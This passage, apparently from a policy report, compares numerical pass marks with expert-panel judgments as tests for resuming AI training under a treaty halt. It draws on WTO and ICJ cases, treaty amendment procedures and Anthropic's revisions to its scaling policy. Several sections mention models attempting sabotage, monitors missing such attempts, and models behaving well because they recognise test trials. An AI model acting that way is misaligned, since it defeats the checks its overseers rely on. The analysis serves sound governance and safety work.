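Under this test, two governments could examine the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions and both win. This suits food safety, where each country can set its own limits, but it suits a shared halt less well. If the panel refuses a run because a minority of specialists thinks it is dangerous, the worst likely result is a wrongful delay. Approving a run because a minority thinks it is safe could result in a wrongful resumption. Drafters who consider a wrongful resumption much worse could say that a respectable minority view is enough for a refusal but not for an approval.

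The Appellate Body also objected to two of the scientists the WTO panel had consulted, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had worked with the international committee on food additives, and the EU was disputing that committee's assessments of the hormones, so they were partly judging their own work. According to a WTO (2008) news item, the EU took the ruling to mean that a state could dispute an international standard without the people who wrote it advising the panel. A court reviewing an AI restart would have the same problem with anyone who had helped write the sabotage evaluation or the developer's safety case. It would also need advisers who hadn't served among the nine specialists, and few people understand frontier training well enough to advise it.

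The Appellate Body found so many errors that it couldn't decide whether the revised ban was lawful, so it told the parties to begin new proceedings. The EU and the United States negotiated a settlement in 2009 instead.

### What "negligible" meant for 150 million apples

In January 1999, New Zealand asked Australia to allow imports of its apples. Almost eight years later, Australian officials finished a risk analysis and recommended strict conditions, mostly because of fire blight. New Zealand challenged the conditions at the WTO and won. The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Apples* (2010) is useful here because Australia had combined numbers with expert judgment, and both drew criticism.

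The officials divided an apple's journey from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian tree into steps. They gave each step a probability, often by choosing a label from this list.

| Label | Australia's description | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely to occur | 70% to 100% |
| Moderate | Would occur with an even probability | 30% to 70% |
| Low | Unlikely to occur | 5% to 30% |
| Very low | Very unlikely to occur | 0.1% to 5% |
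| Extremely low | Extremely unlikely to occur | 1 in a million to 0.1% |
| Negligible | Would almost certainly not occur | 0 to 1 in a million |

The lowest range caused the most trouble. For the chance that an infected apple would pass the disease to a nearby plant, the officials chose "negligible" and treated every value between 0 and 1 in a million as equally likely, which gives an average of 1 in 2 million. They expected New Zealand to export about 150 million apples a year, and estimated that 3.9% of them, or 5.85 million, would carry the bacterium. At the average rate, those apples would infect about three plants a year if every one ended up near a suitable plant. The officials also allowed for apples that wouldn't, and for infections that would die out, but their method could still predict that an event that "would almost certainly not occur" would happen fairly regularly.

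New Zealand calculated that the officials' figures implied an outbreak about once every 22 years. If the top of the "negligible" range had been 1 in 100 million, with everything else unchanged, the result would have been about once every 2,220 years.

A yearly chance of 1 in 22 is about 4.5%, which is "very low" on Australia's scale. The officials rated the consequences of fire blight as "high", and their table combined the two ratings into a "low" risk, one level above what Australia accepted. A yearly chance of 1 in 2,220 is "extremely low", and the same table gives a "very low" risk, which Australia accepted without restrictions. So whether New Zealand's growers faced restrictions could depend on the upper end of one range, which the officials hadn't properly justified.

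The Appellate Body agreed that this flaw alone was serious enough to make the measures unlawful. It also pointed out that such a range gives very different results for products imported in small and large quantities. A treaty that called a failure rate below 1 in a million "negligible" would have the same problem with a heavily used model.

### Why Australia's expert judgment failed

The Australian officials had relied on expert judgment where evidence was limited or varied a lot. Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, describes their analysis as riddled with scientific uncertainty, so some judgment was unavoidable, and nobody at the WTO objected to that. The WTO panel complained that the officials had discussed the evidence at length and then produced a number, with little explanation of how the evidence led to it. They had also sometimes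 used judgment even where data existed.

The Appellate Body rejected Australia's argument that an expert estimate should stand if it falls within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. It defers somewhat to the underlying studies, because judges can't do science, but examines more closely how a government reasons from them, including its use of expert judgment. Under international guidelines on plant pests, officials should also document the whole analysis so that others can see the rationale if a dispute arises.

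Australia also wanted the WTO to review only its final conclusions. The Appellate Body replied that Australian officials had given their reasons at the individual steps and offered no separate argument for the overall result. If the WTO panel couldn't examine the steps, it would have had almost nothing to review. The panel found four of the eight steps in the import process inadequately supported, and it didn't have to show that each flaw alone would have invalidated the overall result.

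A safety case for an AI training run could fail in the same way. Suppose the specialists put the chance that the model attempts serious sabotage at 20%, the chance that its monitors miss the attempt at 10%, and the chance that an undetected attempt ends in catastrophe at 25%. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, below the 1% limit in the fuller panel clause. If the monitors actually miss 40% of attempts, the result is 2% and the run should not go ahead. Judges following the apples case would want to know where the 10% came from. Results from a trial with planted sabotage would be a reasonable basis for it, while agreement among nine eminent people would be a poor one.

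Australia did not have to state its acceptable level of risk as a number, and instead aimed to reduce risk "to a very low level, but not to zero". The Appellate Body has held that a government may use words, as long as they aren't so vague that nobody can check whether a measure meets the goal. The phrase "acceptable risk" on its own might well be too vague.

The Appellate Body wanted less deference on one question. Article 5.6 forbids a measure that restricts trade more than necessary if a milder one would give the same protection. The WTO panel therefore had to judge for itself whether New Zealand's milder alternatives would keep Australia safe enough, and the Appellate Body criticised it for being too reluctant to do so. If an AI treaty promised that the halt would be no stricter than necessary, a developer could ask a court to decide whether a lighter precaution would be safe. Drafters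 who want specialists to make that decision should leave that promise out.

### A moratorium that waited for better science

From June 1999 to August 2003 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops or foods, although it had approval procedures and companies had applied. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO, whose panel found in *EC–Biotech* (2006) that this general moratorium had caused "undue delay", which the SPS Agreement forbids in approval procedures. The panel also examined 27 individual applications and found undue delay in 24.

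The EU argued that the science was still developing and that it needed time to write better rules. The WTO panel accepted that the science was uncertain but didn't think this justified making no decision. Officials could have refused an application, approved it with conditions, or approved it for a limited period and revised the decision when they learned more. The panel didn't rule on whether genetically modified food was safe.

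An agreed halt to AI training wouldn't be an undue delay of this kind, because the parties would have chosen it. But a treaty that lets states apply to restart implies that they will get an answer. Specialists who kept an application open for years while waiting for better evaluations would repeat the EU's mistake. The fuller panel clause avoids this by setting a 90-day deadline and continuing the halt if fewer than seven members agree to a restart. The clause would be safer still if it required the specialists to publish reasons when an application is refused by default, so that they couldn't use a deadlock to avoid explaining themselves.

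The numerical clause avoids this problem once the trials are ready, because a developer can take the test and get a result. But if the custodian never finishes writing the 4,800 trials, nobody can take the test. A state that opposed any restart could cause the same delay by disputing one trial after another.

### Japan's 850 whales

The whaling convention lets a state issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", even while the moratorium forbids commercial hunting. In 2005 Japan began an Antarctic whaling programme called JARPA II under such permits. Australia filed a case against Japan over the programme on 31 May 2010, according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

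Japan argued that the state issuing a whaling permit should decide whether a programme is scientific. The ICJ replied that this can't depend only on that state's view, according to a commentary on the case by Lancaster University (2014). The court adopted an objective standard and asked whether a programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges didn't need to settle what good science is or whether killing whales is right.

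Much of the *Whaling in the Antarctic* judgment concerns the number of minke whales Japan planned to take each season. According to the judgment, Japan's previous programme had originally proposed 825, started with 300 and later moved to 400. Its successor, JARPA II, raised the target to 850, plus or minus 10%. Japan said it needed this many to detect changes in, for example, the age at which whales mature.

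A sample size like this depends on how much precision the research requires. For example, if about half of the whales in a population are pregnant, 400 randomly chosen whales are enough to estimate the proportion to within about 4.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 850 narrow that to 3.4 points. In its plans, Japan calculated sample sizes for various levels of precision and lengths of study, and the results ranged widely. The judges found little explanation of why Japan had chosen the values that led to about 850.

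The catches also counted against Japan. It took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. Protest ships had disrupted the hunts, but Japan still said it could meet its research aims with the smaller catches, which suggested that it had never needed 850. The programme also had no end date, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers after killing about 3,600 minke whales.

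The ICJ let each side's lawyers question the other's scientists. Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist, and Nick Gales, an Australian government whale researcher. Japan called a Norwegian scientist, Lars Walløe, who conceded that Japanese scientists hadn't always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes. This admission was probably more damaging than anything Australia's witnesses said, because it came from Japan's own expert. In the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*, Gales says that Japan "couldn't defend why they were taking up to 850 minke whales".

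On 31 March 2014 the judges ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. They found that the programme "can broadly be characterized as scientific research", as quoted in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, a case summary by the environmental law organisation ELAW. But the evidence didn't show that its design and implementation were reasonable. They criticised the sample sizes and Japan for hardly considering methods that don't kill whales.

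Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, dissented because he thought the convention left the scientific assessment to the state and the Whaling Commission's scientists. He thought the majority had made that assessment itself while claiming not to. Judges Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf also dissented, and broadly thought that a research programme could have a flawed design and still be research. Owada had a point, since it's hard to judge whether a sample is unreasonably large without some opinion about how much data the research needs. But if judges couldn't ask why Japan had chosen a sample of 850 whales, a state could make any hunt lawful by calling it research.

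Japan accepted the ruling and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then published a new plan to take 333 minke whales a year for 12 years, with a fuller explanation of the number. It resumed whaling there in late 2015. Specialists who reviewed the plan for the Whaling Commission said that Japan still hadn't shown why it needed to kill the whales. Australia couldn't easily test the plan in court, because in October 2015 Japan had withdrawn its consent to ICJ cases about marine living resources.

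### How a score and a panel's finding would fare

Judges in these cases mostly examined reasons, documents and procedure. By analogy, a challenge to a decision to resume AI training would depend on what the decision-makers had written down.

| Decision under challenge | What judges could examine | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| A model meets a pass mark in the treaty itself | Whether the custodian ran the agreed trials and counted the failures correctly | Borderline trials |
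| A model meets a pass mark that an agency chose later | The same, and why the agency chose that number | A number with no explanation |
| Specialists approve a run without giving reasons | Who voted, and whether they were eligible | Nothing links the evidence to the result |
| Specialists approve a run and publish their reasons | Whether the evidence supports each important step | An estimate that nobody can trace to evidence |

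The first two rows differ in who chose the number. Australia and Japan each chose their own, 1 in a million and 850 respectively, under treaties that let them decide within limits, so judges could ask them to justify their choices. If the parties write "no more than 1 failure in 4,800 trials" into the treaty, that number is part of the law, and a court would normally apply it even if it was a poor choice. This gives the numerical clause an advantage in court, but it also means a court couldn't easily correct a bad number.

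The advantage is smaller if a technical body can change the pass mark, just as Article IV of the draft treaty would let its secretariat change the computation limits. If that body did not publish its reasons for each new pass mark, the number could be criticized on the same grounds as Japan's.

Secrecy makes a score harder to review. A state that disputes a result will want to see the trials, but a trial is no longer useful as a test once that state's developers have seen it. The treaty could let independent advisers inspect the trials in private, though the losing state might not trust them. Or the custodian could release the disputed trials and write new ones, but then a state could force the custodian to do expensive work every time it complained.

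A bare finding of "acceptable risk" would probably do worst in court, because judges would have almost nothing to review and would have to accept it on trust or send it back. The fuller panel clause would do much better because it requires published reasons. Keeping the structured elicitation records, including each specialist's first and second estimates, would also help. If seven members moved from 3% to 0.5% after the discussion, the record should show what changed their minds.

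Judges who test only whether the reasoning is coherent will approve a well-documented argument that rests on a mistaken view of how models behave, as long as respectable scientists share that view. Panels may also learn to write for the court, producing hundreds of pages that protect them from criticism without improving the decision. But this kind of review is good at catching careless or self-serving decisions, and states under pressure to restart training might make quite a few of them.

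### Years in court

The whaling case took three years and ten months, and Japan kept hunting throughout. In the apples dispute, the WTO appointed its panel in January 2008, and member states adopted the final reports on 17 December 2010 (University of Reading, 2010), almost 12 years after New Zealand first asked to export apples. The volume of evidence is one reason for the delays. In a dispute over plain cigarette packets, the WTO panel read over 80 expert reports and wrote 1,266 pages, according to DFAT's *Executive summary of Australia's appellee submission* (2018). DFAT is Australia's foreign ministry and was defending a ruling in Australia's favour.

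A training run can finish in months. If China challenged an American decision to resume training and won three years later, the model would already exist, and probably its successors too. An AI treaty would therefore need a court with a deadline of perhaps 60 days and a rule that training can't resume until the court decides. A rival could use that rule to delay every run by two months, so the court should be able to dismiss weak complaints within days. Limiting complaints to missing reasons, conflicts of interest and departures from the agreed procedure would also make the 60-day deadline more realistic.

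Deadlines won't help if states can avoid the court. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members until too few remained. A state that loses before a WTO panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined.

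The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. Australia could sue Japan because both had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance for most kinds of dispute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The two countries with the most advanced AI developers would therefore have to accept a court's authority in the treaty, before either knew whose training run would be disputed first.

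## How each kind of test is revised when the science changes

If a halt lasts for decades, the parties will learn a lot about AI that they didn't know when they signed. The numerical clause will still allow one failure in 1,000 trials until somebody amends it. The panel can reinterpret "acceptable risk" as the science changes, or for worse reasons, while the text stays the same. The panel clause therefore needs fewer amendments, but a change to the numerical clause is much easier to notice.

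### How numbers and standards go out of date

Maldonado notes that Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and that Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable models to have exceeded that threshold by 2027. Lawmakers had wanted it to cover only a handful of models. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers can distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its behaviour but uses a fraction of the computation.

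A pass mark can also become impossible to meet. If Annex A required testers to read a model's written reasoning in every trial, and developers later switched to models that don't reason in words, no new model could pass, however safe it was.

Errors in a standard are harder to see. Since 1890 American law has banned contracts "in restraint of trade". In 1911 the Supreme Court held that this ban covers every agreement in which a manufacturer sets a minimum price for shops to charge. In 2007 it decided by five votes to four that such agreements are sometimes legal, although Congress hadn't changed the words of the law. The court had new economic research, but it also had new members, and it's hard to say how much each contributed to the change.

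A change of members could also shift the standard of a panel that needs seven votes out of nine to approve a run. Suppose the highest chance of catastrophe that each member would accept is 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%. A run would get seven votes only if its risk was 0.2% or less. If the two strictest members retired and their successors would each accept 2%, the limit would rise fivefold to 1% without a vote on the change.

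### Numbers that update themselves

Drafters can write a formula instead of a fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a treaty could cut its 10²⁴ limit at the same rate, to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. The formula works only as long as the estimated rate remains accurate.

California considered a less mechanical version. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The May draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model that should perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. The second criterion would have kept covering equally capable models as training became more efficient. The final draft replaced that criterion with a minimum training cost of $100 million. A state agency could have changed the computation figure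 from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure, so the law would have excluded larger and larger training runs as computing became cheaper.

The European Union lets its Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The EU also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Such comparisons suit a trigger threshold better than an exit threshold, because a model can be safer than all its rivals and still be dangerous.

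### Changing a treaty's numbers without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows its numbers to be changed through a procedure called adjustment. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs. A party can then propose a faster or slower cut in a chemical that the treaty already controls, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties, and it binds even those that voted against it.

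The original treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustment took effect in about eight months. An amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals, took more than two years because enough states had to ratify it first.

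In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the power to outvote a state has mattered mostly as a threat. It would be harder to get states to accept being outvoted in an AI treaty. If the treaty required a majority of the states with frontier developers, and only the United States and China had them, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, lets states opt out instead. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, amendments took effect only after two-thirds of governments had accepted them. Many governments never got round to it, and the amendments of the following years stalled. The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as agreement:

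1. The IMO circulates a technical amendment at least six months before a committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the governments present and voting adopt it.
3. Governments have a set period to object, usually two years and never less than one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors.

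After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to introduce security rules for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and brought into force in July 2004. But the right to object is a serious weakness for a halt, because the state that objects to a stricter test may be the one about to train a dangerous model.

| Way of changing the number | Time | Who has to follow the change |
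|---|---|---|
| EU threshold amendment | 3 to 6 months, after the Commission adopts it | Every developer the law covers |
| Montreal adjustment | About 12 months from the proposal | All parties |
| IMO tacit acceptance | At least 24 months from the proposal | All parties except objectors |
| Montreal amendment of 2016, which added a group of refrigerant gases | 26 months from adoption | Only states that ratify it |

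AI evaluations become obsolete in about the time these procedures take. FrontierMath's hardest problems lasted 14 months, and OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after releasing it. An evaluation that lasts 14 months from the day researchers finish it would have about two months of useful life left when it took effect if the parties adopted it by adjustment. Under tacit acceptance, it would be obsolete ten months before it took effect. Those benchmarks became obsolete while developers were releasing stronger models every few months. An effective halt should therefore make evaluations last longer, though trials could still leak or turn out to be faulty.

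The parties could avoid most of this delay by letting the custodian replace trials without a vote and keeping the treaty procedure for the pass mark. The custodian would then have to show that the new trials are as hard as the old ones, because easier trials would loosen the test even if the pass mark stayed the same. Running the same model on both sets isn't enough if it rarely fails, because a model that averages 12 failures in 4,800 trials could easily fail anywhere from 6 to 19 in a particular set. Models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave would give a better comparison, since they fail hundreds of times.

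### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If an AI halt has a sunset clause, a state that wants to restart training only has to block the renewal. If the resumption test expires while the halt continues, a state that wants to keep its rivals from training can block a new test. Letting only the test expire is safer if resuming training wrongly is worse than delaying it wrongly, but it could make a temporary halt permanent.

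A scheduled review requires the parties to reconsider the test, but the test stays in force if they do nothing. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality limits every five years, but the agency kept its limit for lead at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre from 1978 until 2008. It cut the limit to 0.15 that year, after a court ordered it to complete a review. The parties to a halt should therefore decide in advance what happens if they miss a review date.

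### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, an average of one revision every four months.

Anthropic (2023) described the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a commitment that "will evolve over time". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It also set a three-month testing interval and wanted a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed the safety testing would still be well short of the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in effective computation. For one of Claude 3's tests, the boundary was completing at least half of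 a set of autonomy tasks, with one success in ten attempts enough for each task. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* objects that this boundary is difficult to translate into risk to society.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Instead, it would use the best available evidence to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. According to its changelog, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

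Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't fully followed the first version. It had finished its latest round of testing three days late, and in one field it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The new version extended the interval between rounds of testing to six months and dropped the buffer. Both changes had a reasonable technical explanation, but they also relaxed rules the company had just failed to meet.

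Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it narrowed the security standard for the next safety level, ASL-3, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The same month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users bypassing its safeguards.

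### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Version 3.0 ended the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic (2026) replaced it with a roadmap of public goals for safety, which it calls nonbinding, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Under the current version, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it can't yet match.

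Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial didn't settle how high the risk was, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. The second reason was that governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the third was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company feared that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

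Critics reply that Anthropic loosened its commitments when they began to constrain it. The timing gives them some support. On 10 February 2026 the company said that it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change written in a personal capacity, answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that outsiders could never have relied on the policy to stop training once stopping became expensive.

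### Rewording a threshold while models approach it

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024. It split the threshold in two in March 2025 and changed the wording again in February, April and July 2026. Under the February version, AI met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective computation each year, they would have to improve by 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year to meet the threshold.

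The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a METR investigation in which employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores had been rising at only 1.9 times the earlier rate.

In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. The change makes sense because the company wants to detect acceleration that leads to more acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, one week after the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

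Having a precise threshold didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed it by July.

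On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, on the basis of "what we expect from future models". This counts against the view that it only revises its judgments in its own favour. But it had already removed the unconditional pause, so the admission had smaller consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier. Anthropic also redacted some of the forecasts METR had seen, so METR couldn't publish them and outsiders can't check the basis for the decision.

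### Revising the test during a halt

Once a halt is in force, everyone knows which models a change to the test would help. Suppose an American model fails 3 of the 4,800 trials, when the fuller numerical clause allows only one, and American researchers then report that two of those trials were faulty. They may be right, but they would have looked for faults whether or not there were any, and so would a Chinese developer whose model had failed.

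Who asks for a looser test helps the parties judge whether the request is justified. Suppose 30% of test sets are too strict. A state whose model has failed asks for a looser test 90% of the time if the set is too strict and 60% of the time if it isn't, so only 39% of its requests are justified. A state whose own model has already passed gains nothing by helping a rival. If it asks 20% of the time when the set is too strict and 1% of the time when it isn't, 90% of its requests are justified. The parties therefore have good reason to trust the second state's request more, even if both states submit the same technical report.

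A revision procedure fixed beforehand reduces the need for such guesses. The treaty could have auditors look for faulty trials before anyone tells them which models failed which trials. It should also give the decision to someone other than the applicant. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a responsible officer propose changes to the company's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Because Anthropic must record each change, outsiders can trace the history above, but they can't refuse a revision. Similarly, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the company will review its progress in January and extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied.

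A self-serving change to the test is less useful if it takes effect after a delay. If a looser pass mark applies only after 12 months, the state that proposed it can't use it for the model that has just failed, and its rivals have time to catch up. Anthropic, by contrast, may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. But with a delay, a safe model blocked by an obvious mistake in the test has to wait a year for the correction. Delay is also dangerous when the parties want to tighten the test, because developers could hurry to pass the old one.

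A supermajority requirement protects against a small coalition that wants to restart training, but it can also keep a numerical limit in place after the science no longer supports it, as with the whaling moratorium. It makes most sense for changes to the level of risk the parties accept, and much less for replacing a trial that contains a typo.

If wrongful resumption is much worse than wrongful delay, it should be easier to tighten the test than to loosen it. Tightening it might take a simple majority, and loosening it three-quarters. Over time, though, this could make the test impossible to pass. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that the parties make the permitted failure rate ten times lower, and a 5% chance that they make it ten times higher. After ten years the permitted rate will typically have fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300,000, and a developer would need almost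 a million trials without a failure to show that it meets the limit. States that are behind in AI would have a motive to vote for each reduction.

The parties could make the test easy to tighten but add a sunset clause. A simple majority could make the test stricter at once, but the old pass mark would return after two years unless three-quarters of the parties confirmed the new one. To stop the same majority from renewing the restriction indefinitely, the treaty could require new evidence for each renewal, and an independent body would have to accept that evidence before the vote.

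## Tests that combine a numerical floor with an expert determination

A treaty can use a numerical score and an expert panel together, though nobody has settled how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds lists the use of different thresholds together as an open question. The four designs below differ mainly in what happens when the score and the panel disagree.

### Four designs

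A numerical floor is a minimum score that is necessary for resumption but not sufficient. If a model fails the sabotage evaluation, its developer can't restart training, even if the expert panel thinks it should. If the model passes, the panel decides and may still refuse. American nuclear regulators treat changes to a plant similarly. They consider a request if the calculated increase in risk is small, but they can still reject it.

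Alternatively, a number can serve only to trigger a review. The Frontier Model Forum thinks limits on training computation are at best an initial filter for models that need a closer look. Under the panel clause, 10²⁴ FLOP already works this way. Every larger run goes to the specialists, and the figure has no further influence. A trigger is riskier when it exempts some runs from review. If the panel saw only models that had failed the sabotage evaluation, training could restart after a pass without anyone examining the model.

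Under a presumption, the score determines the outcome unless the panel gives reasons to depart from it. For example, a pass might let training resume after 90 days unless seven of the nine specialists publish evidence that the score is misleading, perhaps because the model recognised the trials. The specialists who oppose resuming therefore need the votes, whereas under a floor those who favour it do. A five-to-four split would let training resume under this presumption but leave the halt in force under a floor that requires seven approvals.

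Numbers can also set how much training each approval allows. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations. A treaty could make this a fixed procedure. The panel might approve a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the resulting model's score would determine whether the limit rises to 9 × 10²⁴. Both original clauses had to rely on evidence about an earlier model, and smaller steps make that model more similar to the next one.

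### What a second check does to the errors

Suppose an unsafe system passes the numerical test 20% of the time and wins the panel's approval 20% of the time. A safe system passes the test 90% of the time and wins approval 80% of the time. If the two checks make their mistakes independently and a system must pass both, an unsafe system gets through 4% of the time and a safe one 72% of the time.

| What the treaty requires | Wrongful resumption, as a share of unsafe systems | Wrongful delay, as a share of safe systems |
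|---|---|---|
| Passing score only | 20% | 10% |
| Panel approval only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 4% | 28% |
| Either | 36% | 2% |

If a system must pass both checks, an unsafe one gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A safe one gets through 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, so the treaty wrongly delays the other 28%. If passing either check is enough, an unsafe system gets through 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, and a safe one is wrongly delayed 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. The trigger that sends only models that fail the benchmark to the panel has the same error rates as this either-check rule, even though its drafters might describe it as an extra safeguard.

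A presumption has error rates between those of using the score alone and those of requiring both checks. If seven votes from the specialists block a system, and they reach seven for half of the unsafe systems that pass and 5% of the safe systems that pass, the wrongful resumption rate is 10% and the wrongful delay rate is 14.5%.

Among 100 applications, of which 20 are unsafe, adding a panel to the numerical test prevents 3.2 wrongful resumptions and causes 14.4 more wrongful delays. The parties should therefore require both checks if a wrongful resumption is more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful delay. Anyone who accepts the earlier ratio of 99 to 1 should want both, since that ratio is far above 4.5.

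The 4% figure, however, assumes that the panel's errors are independent of the benchmark's. If the panel bases its decision on the same benchmark, it will tend to approve the unsafe systems that the benchmark missed. The relevant rate is how often the panel approves unsafe systems that have already passed the benchmark.

| Share of unsafe systems with a passing score that the panel approves | Wrongful resumption when the treaty requires both |
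|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the panel adds no protection against unsafe systems. If it also refuses every safe system that fails the test, wrongful delay is 20%, and the combined test makes the same errors as the panel alone.

The first row is more encouraging. Specialists who concentrate on what the sabotage trials can't detect might do better than independent ones, even if they are no better on average. They could misjudge many of the models that fail the test, and those mistakes would do no harm because the floor stops those models anyway.

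So the second check helps to the extent that its evidence differs from the first's. If a model behaves well because it recognises the trials, nine specialists who read the records of those trials will probably be fooled too. They need other evidence, and the four organisations now assessing OpenAI get some. ITPro reports that their access can include training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Goodfire, for example, will analyse models during training runs.

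Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to thezvi, it will examine four claims:

- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Only the claim about evaluations relies mainly on the same kind of evidence as a sabotage score. Training records could show that a developer accidentally rewarded deception, and records of internal use show what a model did when it had less reason to suspect it was being tested.

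The assessors still depend on OpenAI for nearly everything they see, and thezvi complains that they have less than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. A monitoring weakness like the one METR and Redwood found could leave a gap in the company's records and mislead every assessor at once.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines a presumption with official judgment. It imposes extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A model can fall into this group by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

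A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as benchmark results, the size of the model and how many businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also amend the figure.

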